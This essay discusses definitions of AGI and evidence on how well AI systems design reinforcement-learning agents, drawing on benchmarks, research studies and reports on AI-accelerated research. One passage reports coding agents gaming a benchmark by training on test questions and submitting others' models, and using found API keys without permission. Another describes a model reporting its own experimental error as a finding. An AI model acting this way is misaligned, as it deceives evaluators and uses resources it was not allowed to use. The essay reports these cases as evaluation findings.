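Another gap in Ngo's definition is that a t-AGI only has to beat most experts at *most* cognitive tasks. A system could be hopeless at designing RL agents and still qualify for any value of t, even a century. A time-limited definition implies that an AGI can design good RL agents only if the definition requires success at *every* task that experts can do in time t, and t is long enough for an expert to design a good agent.

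| What the designer has to do | Example | Rough time needed by people who know the field |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a known method | The game with five squares, or Pong | Ten minutes to a few days |
| Adapt a method that fails | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Weeks to months |
| Invent a better method | AlphaZero or MuZero | A year or more, for a team |

These times are estimates, because research papers rarely report how long the work took. Nearly two years passed between the AlphaZero and MuZero papers, though the team probably didn't spend all of that time on MuZero. Ngo might choose shorter times, since he lists running scientific experiments as a one-day task and making new scientific discoveries as a one-month task in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. But even a one-month limit would exclude a project that needs two years, unless a large enough group could divide up the work.

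Producing an agent also takes at least as long as training it, however skilled the designer is. Even an expert who already had AlphaZero's finished code and all of DeepMind's chips could not complete the nine-hour chess run or the 34-hour Go run in eight hours, although her chess program would have overtaken Stockfish after about four.

The argument works with some time limits, but which ones depends on what "good" means. A one-hour limit covers little more than simple uses of known methods. A limit of several years for a team covers nearly everything DeepMind did, which makes the time-limited definition almost the same as the wide one.

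### Playing Go by building a Go player

During the match in Seoul, Aja Huang sat opposite Lee Sedol and placed the stones that AlphaGo chose. Huang, a strong amateur player, would have had very little chance of beating Lee with his own moves, but as one of AlphaGo's main designers he had helped build a program that beat Lee.

An AI system could do the same. Suppose a system loses at Go to any decent club player when it chooses its own moves. It then writes a program like AlphaZero, trains it for a day and a half, and plays whatever the program recommends. The system can now beat every human. If the wide definition requires only that a system achieve what people achieve, this system meets it for Go, even though it still plays badly on its own.

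A time-limited test could give either verdict. At a minute per move, the system loses if it is challenged without warning but wins if it has two days to prepare. Ngo and Byrnes had a similar disagreement about how to treat the years of work behind Ed Witten's quick answers. A test that times only the game leaves out the player's preparation, which matters most.

The ability to design reinforcement-learning agents also helps with the objection that a list of human skills never ends. A general system does not have to start with every skill if it can build a specialist program when it needs one. Some of these programs would do things no person can do unaided, just as AlphaZero plays chess better than any human. People already have access to superhuman abilities through the programs they design, so an AGI that only matched them as designers would too.

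An AGI could gain only some abilities by designing RL agents, because reinforcement learning works best when practice is easy to get and success is easy to measure. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game in its main experiment, which is more than ten years of continuous play. An agent can't found millions of companies to learn which decisions lead to a profit, and there is no simple measure of how good a fugue is. A system could therefore be excellent at designing RL agents and still lack many of the abilities the wide definition requires.

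It matters little whether people count as having the finished program's abilities or only as its designers, because even in the second case the AGI has to match their design, which gives it a Go player. But the AGI has to build the program itself. If its developers give it a copy of AlphaZero, its wins are evidence of what the developers can do.

### I. J. Good and machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good published a closely related argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

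Both arguments treat designing machines as one of the things intelligent beings do. But Good assumes a machine that is already far better than people, while the argument about RL agents requires only one that can match them. Its conclusion is also much weaker. AlphaZero is better than its designers at chess but cannot design anything, so an AGI that built another AlphaZero would not have taken a step towards an intelligence explosion.

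Getting from one argument to the other requires the AGI to design a better designer. If people build an AGI, building one becomes a human achievement, so the wide definition requires the AGI to be able to do it too. Alexander describes a similar regress, in which anyone who shows that RL agents can learn chess ought to show next that RL agents can design agents that learn chess, then that they can design agents that design such designers, and so on.

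He suggests cutting the regress short with an environment that rewards an agent for designing good agents. The environment picks a random number k and requires the agent to use exactly k keystrokes to write a new agent, the "child", along with a proof that the child's program always produces an action. It then measures how good the child is and gives the parent that score as its reward. An invalid answer earns −1.

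Because the environment sets the child's length at random, the parent can't raise its score by choosing to write many short, simple children. Suppose a simple child takes ten keystrokes to write and earns 1 point, while the best possible child takes 100 keystrokes and earns 2. If the parent could choose the length, it would write the simple child ten times and earn 10 points in the 100 keystrokes it takes to write the best child once. When the environment sets the length, the parent does better by writing the best child it can fit.

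The scheme depends on a reliable measure of how good an agent is, which nobody has. A set of video games could substitute for one, but the parent might then design children that are good only at those games. Alexander thought that if existing agents designed children better than themselves, it might be "the beginning of the singularity", though he doubted this would happen.

A machine that can improve on its own design will not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. If each generation designs a successor that is 10% better by some measure, then after 50 generations the system is about 117 times as good as the first AGI. But if improvements get harder to find and each gain is half as large as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), progress levels off at about 21% above the first AGI. Good's argument explains why self-improvement could happen, but doesn't establish which pattern the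 improvement would follow.

### Whether building a tool gives you the skill

Someone who builds a pocket calculator can use it to multiply two twelve-digit numbers in seconds, but that does not make her good at mental arithmetic. Similarly, a system that consults a Go program has not learned Go. The system may be unable to explain why a move is good or notice when the program makes a mistake. Burnell and colleagues had a similar concern about counting a calculator as part of a person's intelligence.

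Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the boundary between a mind and its tools is less clear than this. They imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook.

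Clark and Chalmers do not count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and endorsed the information when he wrote it down. A Go program could meet the first three for an AI system. The fourth is harder to meet, because the program produces moves the system has never considered. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary, and a calculator would not meet it either.

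The boundary is even less clear for software. Huang could not install AlphaGo in his brain, but an AI system could call a Go network whenever it needed one. It could also train its own network to imitate the Go network's moves until it no longer needed to call the Go network. There would then be little reason to deny that the system itself can play Go.

The objection is right about skill, but it does not affect the numbered argument, whose conclusion is only that an AGI can *design* good RL agents. It does affect the claim that a system that plays Go badly counts as able to play it. Under the wide definition, that claim depends on whether the system must match the human achievement of beating a champion by any means or that of understanding the game well enough to do it alone. People have beaten a champion through AlphaGo, and the best players come close to the necessary understanding by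 studying for most of their lives. A system with a Go program has matched only the achievement of beating a champion by any means.

Alexander makes a similar distinction himself. He accepts that RL might help people invent a new programming language or a better chip, which might in turn help them build an AGI. But he would not say that RL had then led directly to AGI, just as nobody credits the inventor of the sail with discovering America. His example concerns a tool that helps somebody else. AlphaGo's designers built it to beat champions, so they have a much better claim to its victories than the inventor of the sail has to the discovery of America.

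### How much of the work the computers did

AlphaZero needed thousands of chips, and the 2013 Atari paper raised the question of what two decades of hardware improvements might add to the approach behind the old backgammon program. Plaat says that before then, many students had tried neural networks in game programs and found them too slow and inaccurate. If faster chips account for most of the progress, DeepMind's record is weaker evidence of human ingenuity than it seems.

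But the ideas also made a measurable difference. DQN uses experience replay, which means it stores its past experiences and learns from them repeatedly in random order. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN did far worse without it. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a similar test on MuZero. When they trained a comparable network with ordinary Q-learning and no search, it learned *Ms. Pac-Man* more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

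They also compared agents trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score across the games was 231% for an earlier agent called Rainbow, 431% for one called LASER and 731% for a version of MuZero. The agents did not necessarily use equal amounts of computing, so better hardware may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

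AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, almost 900 times fewer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AlphaZero chose much better positions to examine, because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware and AlphaZero did far more calculation for each position.

The wide definition is consistent with computing power having been essential, because resources are one of its conditions. An AGI that needs 5,000 chips to build a strong Go player needs the same resources people did. It would be unfair to judge its design ability by its failure with a laptop, or to credit its ideas alone if it succeeded with a million chips. A useful test has to fix the amount of computing power, which should cover failed experiments as well as the final training run, since people needed those too.

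### Whether minds or civilisations build intelligent machines

Chollet disputed Good's argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain achieves very little without a body, an environment and a culture, and that most human intelligence is stored outside brains, in books, tools and institutions. None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed something more intelligent than themselves. Chollet thought that if people ever do, it will be the work of civilisation as a whole. He added that civilisation already improves itself without an intelligence explosion, because each advance makes the next one harder to find.

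The history of RL agents supports part of this. No individual at DeepMind could have built MuZero without decades of other people's work. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) make a similar point about quantum mechanics, aeronautical engineering and Baked Alaska.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Chollet in December 2017. One of his main points was that brains matter enormously even if they need a culture to achieve anything. For example, the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky grew up among people who tried hard to teach him, but he never acquired human language as people do. A better mind might get much more out of the same libraries and laboratories than people do.

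AlphaGo Zero gives Yudkowsky some support. People had studied Go for more than 2,000 years and passed on what they learned, but the program surpassed them all within days without seeing any human games. Chollet could answer that a civilisation designed AlphaGo Zero and made its chips, and that Go is a tiny, closed system where a program can practise without waiting for real-world results. Both points are fair. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can master a subject without inherited knowledge of it, but designing other machines may still require a civilisation.

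The wide definition of AGI lets AI systems work in groups and start with what people already know. Chollet's essay mostly objects to expecting one isolated program to do everything, which the argument about RL agents doesn't do. If a civilisation built MuZero, then a large group of AGIs with the same libraries and chips should be able to build something like it. Chollet's point does count against testing a single copy of a model for an afternoon and using the result to judge what such a group could design.

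## How well AI systems now design reinforcement-learning agents

To test directly whether AI can design good RL agents, researchers could give a group of AI systems some unfamiliar games, a supply of chips and several months, then compare their agent with the best ones people have designed. Most studies test a smaller part of the job, with people choosing the problem, supplying the learning algorithm or deciding what counts as success. Readers can easily credit the AI with work that those people did.

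### Writing rewards for simulated robots

Deciding what earns a reward is one of the hardest parts of designing an agent. A robot hand learning to spin a pen could get a point for each complete turn, but at first it would have almost no reward to learn from, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, such as keeping the fingertips close to the pen. These can go wrong as easily as giving a point for every move in the five-square game. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of RL researchers and practitioners designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not optimal.

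The Eureka system used GPT-4 to automate the trial and error of writing reward functions, the small programs that calculate an agent's reward. GPT-4 received the code of a simulation and a short description of the task, and wrote 16 reward functions. Eureka trained an agent with each one and picked the one whose agent did best. It then gave GPT-4 a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 reward functions for every task.

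Writing so many versions also made it likely that at least one would work despite bugs. If only 30% of the programs had worked, the chance that all 16 in a batch failed would have been 0.7^16, or about 0.3%. In practice, every first batch contained at least one program that ran.

The researchers compared GPT-4's rewards with those that RL experts had written when they created the tasks. The 29 tasks involved ten kinds of simulated robot. In one task, a pair of robot hands had to pass an object from one to the other. The paper reports that Eureka beat the experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure seems to count ties as wins. The paper's breakdown shows Eureka matching or beating the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

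The comparison did not equalise effort between Eureka and the human experts. Ma and colleagues used settings that worked well with the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts. However, Eureka could test hundreds of candidate rewards against the measure of success used in the comparison, and the study did not control for how many versions the experts had tried.

GPT-4 had probably not memorised the answers, because both sets of tasks were released around or after the end of its training data. Most of its reward functions also had little in common with the experts', especially on hard tasks. Its results did not come only from making many guesses, because writing 16 reward functions, learning from them and writing 16 more worked better than writing 32 at once. When the researchers replaced the detailed summary with only a score, the average result on the first nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

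People supplied the simulations, the learning algorithm, its settings and the measure of success. That measure did not always capture what people wanted. In one experiment, a person described in words how a simulated humanoid should improve its running. The resulting gait was slightly slower than the one Eureka had found by itself, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

Training a robot hand to spin a pen also required an idea from the researchers. When the hand trained on this task from the start, it could not complete a single cycle, even with the reward GPT-4 had written. The researchers first trained it to turn the pen to random positions, and then continued the training on spinning. This adapted a method that had failed, as did starting an Atari agent from positions that people had reached.

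### Training small language models

By 2026, coding agents (language models that write and run programs on their own) could do much more of the work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether they can do post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The coding agent gets a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, a powerful GPU. It must find or create training data, choose a method, write the code and run the training.

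The test is similar to designing an RL agent, because developers often use reinforcement learning in post-training. The tasks are not the same, however, because a coding agent can also train the model on examples of good answers, without a reward.

The best coding agent scored 23.2% on average, while the official versions of the same models scored 51.1%. The comparison is unfair to both sides. The companies that made the official versions had far more time and computing power than the agent, which had ten hours and one chip. But they also wanted a model that was good at everything, while the agent only had to prepare for one test. That helps explain how GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, beat the official version of Google's Gemma-3-4B at calling software functions, with a score of 89%.

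Newer models have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November for one base model, Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Not given | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4% | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 0% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
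| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 4.9% | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 0% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 6.1% | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| **Weighted average** | **4.5%** | **36.5%** | **30.8%** | **44.8%** |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. It beat the official version at calling functions and came close in science, but was far behind on open-ended requests. Opus 4.8 did much better on those requests but much worse at programming. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat the official version on medical conversations but scored zero at calling functions. Each system can clearly do good work, but none does so on all seven tests.

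Some coding agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model somebody else had trained and submitting it. Others found API keys, which give access to paid AI services, and used them without permission to generate training data. A high score is evidence of design ability only if the graders catch such cheating.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes how people have also raised the scores by organising the coding agents' work. One system, AutoTrainess, divides the job into steps for planning, preparing data, training, evaluation and keeping records. Another, DataMaster, keeps a tree of attempts to prepare the data and stores what was learned from each one. These systems work, but people supplied some of the knowledge of how to do research, such as the need to keep a record of failed experiments. RSI-Dojo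 is meant to remove the need for such help by generating many practice tasks, so that a model can learn the skill in training.

An older benchmark, OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), asks AI systems to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best model in the first tests scored 21%. On three of the papers, researchers with machine-learning PhDs reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. The model led early on, but the researchers overtook it after about a day, much as in RE-Bench. These models are long obsolete. Reproducing a published result is also easier than adapting a method that fails, because the researcher already knows that the published method works.

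### A learning rule that a computer found

People wrote the correction rule in the five-square game and the rules behind DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes using a computer to search for the rule instead.

The five-square game can illustrate part of the idea. A search could try many values in place of the 0.5 in the correction rule and keep whichever made agents learn fastest. A value of 1 works well in that game because a move always has the same result. It would be a bad choice in a game that involves luck, because the agent's estimate for a move would depend only on the last time it tried that move. A search therefore needs many different games to find a rule that works widely.

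The search by Oh and colleagues could change far more than one number. Researchers normally decide what an agent should predict, such as its future reward. In this experiment, each agent produced a policy and several sets of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second neural network used the agent's actions and rewards to calculate targets for the policy and the numbers, and the agent then adjusted its outputs toward those targets. The second network was therefore the learning rule, and it also determined what the numbers came to mean.

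This network started out random, so at first the agents learned nothing useful. The researchers trained a population of agents to play games in many environments and measured how much reward they earned after following the rule for a while. They then adjusted the second network in the direction that would have increased this reward, and repeated the process.

The researchers called one rule Disco57, after the 57 Atari games they used to find it. The search took about 600 million steps in each game, equivalent to three ordinary experiments on all 57 games. On a scale where a human tester scores 1, the middle half of Disco57's results averaged 13.86, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). No rule designed by people had scored as high on this benchmark.

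Disco57 also worked well on games the search had never used, including NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, so the rule did not suit only the 57 Atari games used to find it. A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider range of environments and was stronger still. The agents' numbers also predicted things that nobody had designed them to predict, such as when a large reward was coming and how uncertain the agent's policy would soon be.

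This is an invention in the third and hardest sense of "good", and a computer found the rule. But nine researchers designed the search. They decided what information the rule could use, which environments to include and what counted as improvement. They also had the idea of looking for a learning rule, and had worked on it for years. When *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier version of this work, it was still an open question whether a search could replace basic concepts such as estimates of future reward.

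The search that produced Disco57 had no ability to switch to studying robots or to recognize that a different kind of experiment would be more useful. It was limited to its task, as AlphaZero is limited to board games. If a general AI system had thought of the search, written the code and run it, Disco57 would count as that system's achievement, just as a Go program's wins would count as the achievement of a general system that built the program. Because Disco57 is instead a human achievement, the wide definition now also requires an AGI to be able to design such a search, which makes the definition slightly more demanding.

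Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may lead the design of RL algorithms in future. If they are right, the best RL agents could come from narrow search programs, and an AI system could use these programs very well without having many ideas of its own.

### Research at Epoch AI

Inventing a method like MuZero requires choosing a promising question, planning experiments and interpreting the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested models on this kind of work by giving them its own staff's tasks. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet.

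Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. They stress that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

In a pilot experiment, Astra had to evaluate other models but gave them too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, when the fault lay in its own experiment. This mistake is especially relevant to designing RL agents, because designers constantly have to work out why an agent failed. An agent that scores zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* might have a bug, bad settings or a method that cannot work, and the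 designer has to find out which.

Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference could do a lot of damage in a long project, because a model may keep working on its own idea when a person has already proposed a better one.

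The claim that no model passed any task makes the models look less capable than they are, because in the October round Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Its tasks also do not include designing RL agents, but the study is still good evidence about research judgement, which the other benchmarks hardly test.

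### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones, so the speed of their progress is another source of evidence. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

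The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models.

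METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's figures to estimate AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives almost the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone raises the pace to

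1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This result depends heavily on METR's guess that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, and it is not a second measurement. If AI accounted for only half, the result would be 1.45. With METR's 80% but the lower figure for all developers, it would be 1.32.

Lifland and colleagues also point out that a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress is much more impressive than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. Researchers need chips to run their experiments, and working faster does not give them more chips. The estimate surprised the group, because less than three months earlier its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The estimate was the biggest reason the group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

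Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's public statements were more cautious. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

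Estimates of how much AI helps individual people vary even more. METR ran a controlled trial in which developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, so METR (2026) concluded in February that the results were unreliable and probably too low. The AI Futures Project cites a factor of 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's research and an average of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff. In a larger survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

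Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Trying to avoid relying on people's opinions, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

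| Evidence | What it estimates | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial of developers | Speed of programming | 1.04–1.2, probably too low |
| METR's survey | Value of people's own work | 1.4–2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Effect of AI on their work | 4 |
| Kwa | Output of Anthropic's researchers | More than 2 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Pace of progress, from all causes | About 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Pace of progress, due to AI | 1.7 |

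None of these figures measures how much of the invention AI does. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing and fixing code. If AI reduced that time to almost nothing, they would work about twice as fast even if it contributed no ideas. AI may be contributing many ideas at Anthropic, but we can't tell from a twofold speed-up alone.

### What AI can do in each sense of "good"

AI systems can apply known reinforcement-learning methods. In 2023, GPT-4 could already write good reward functions for a standard algorithm, and the coding agents of 2026 can also prepare the data, write the training code and run it. If a definition of AGI only requires an agent that plays Pong, they would have no difficulty with the reinforcement-learning part.

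AI systems can sometimes adapt a method that fails. *PostTrainBench* gives them ten hours for work that might take people weeks, and the best ones now get fairly close to the official models. But their results are uneven, and some of the improvement came from workflows that people designed. Adapting a method starts with finding out why it failed, and a system that mistakes its own errors for discoveries, as Astra did with the token limit, will often adapt the wrong thing. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described Astra as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. That seems about right, since Astra, like an intern, can do useful research but needs somebody to check it.

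There is only weak evidence that a general AI system can invent a better RL method without people directing the work. Disco57 is a better method, but people designed the search that found it. At Anthropic, people and AI work together, and the public cannot see who contributed what.

We can't conclude that AI is unable to invent new reinforcement-learning (RL) methods. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep a new training method secret, and the redactions might well hide one that an AI system invented. AI has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it can clearly do original work in at least one field. Mathematics may be easier in one important way, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new RL method requires training many agents.

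A convincing test would give a group of AI systems a fixed number of chips and let them work for months, without human direction, on designing an agent. Reproducing MuZero would not be enough, because current models were trained on the paper. The new agent would have to learn unpublished games better than MuZero or Disco103. The researchers would have to keep those games secret until the work was finished, so that the AI systems could not tailor the agent to them.

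## How verdicts, forecasts and contracts change with the definition

OpenAI's leaders disagreed about whether the company had built AGI when it released GPT-6 Astra. Fried and others reported that Brockman thought it had. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) notes that about a week earlier, Altman had said OpenAI was not quite there, but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time, the company's chief research officer said it was 80% of the way there. All three knew what the models could do, so they probably disagreed at least partly about what the term requires.

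### The argument that AGI arrived by February 2026

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argued seven months before Astra that language models were already AGI. It starts with two cases that can be classified without an exact boundary: people, who clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which clearly lacks it. On its account, general intelligence requires competence in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. It doesn't require perfection or universal mastery, since everyone makes mistakes and nobody can do every cognitive task. Nor does it require a mind that works like a human one, or abilities beyond ours.

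Chen and colleagues want to judge whether machines are intelligent the way we judge other people, by what they say and do, without examining their brains. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes their three tiers of evidence. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical and creative matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues thought language models had reached the expert level. They did not require the superhuman level, because very few people reach it.

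Chen and colleagues also did not require fast learning. Critics point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. This fits the wide definition, which allows as much time for learning as people could have. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, taking ten years to learn what a human learns in one would count against a machine.

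The comment's view of autonomy is harder to reconcile with the wide definition. Chen and colleagues accept that February's models did not form their own goals and typically acted only when a user gave them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if its answers were always correct, even though it spoke only when asked. That seems right about intelligence, but an oracle that knew everything about rockets would get people to the Moon only if they asked it the right questions in the right order. Those people would play the role of the angels in Byrnes's analogy.

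In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that the comment redefines AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, while the comment relies heavily on benchmarks, which companies can train for. They cite research on medical tests in which models stayed accurate even when important information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. They also argue that language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to formulate the task, evaluate the result and correct mistakes.

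Their history of the term is selective. They treat economic definitions as a recent weakening of the concept, but Gubrud's 1997 description already covered industrial work, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. They also dismissed AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems as mostly fast searches through existing techniques. That is much less convincing now that an internal OpenAI model has found a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Their point about dependence on people remains more convincing. Like the oracle example, it concerns the gap between answering questions and carrying out projects, and whether it disqualifies a system depends on which of the two AGI means.

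In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and machines by behaviour alone. Engineers know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do without supposing that they are intelligent. We have no such explanation for people. However, neuroscientists may one day explain the human brain just as fully, and people would still be intelligent. Every program also has a mechanism, so by this standard no achievement could show that a program was an AGI, however long it took.

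### Comparing Astra with many proposed tests

For its September report, the AGI Society collected tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950 and compared them with Astra's public results, rather than choosing a definition. The list includes the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, DeepMind's levels and the Lovelace Test, which a program passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain. Other entries cover robots, self-driving cars and automated science.

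The report found that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Astra had strong results in several areas, including reasoning, programming and unfamiliar games, but nobody had directly tested it in others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence in the report came from earlier GPT models. These gaps don't show that Astra lacks the untested abilities, but anyone who announces AGI based on the existing results is assuming that Astra has those abilities or that they don't matter.

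For one of the tests, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many people can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Three would be exceptional for anyone: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that completed only the other seven would fail, so it would have to do at least one of these three to pass. This standard is lower than the wide definition, but almost no human could meet it.

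The AGI Society also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra could have found it. Someone claiming that OpenAI's systems together amount to an AGI could fairly count both models' abilities, just as people credit humanity with both surgery and mathematics. But the systems would then have to divide the work themselves, without OpenAI's staff passing it between them.

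### Two scores for the same model

The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the harness supplies it again. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier requests and condenses it when it gets too long.

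ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score by about 80 percentage points. The worst result with the Provider Adapter was far above the best with the standard harness. The extra memory also saved money, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

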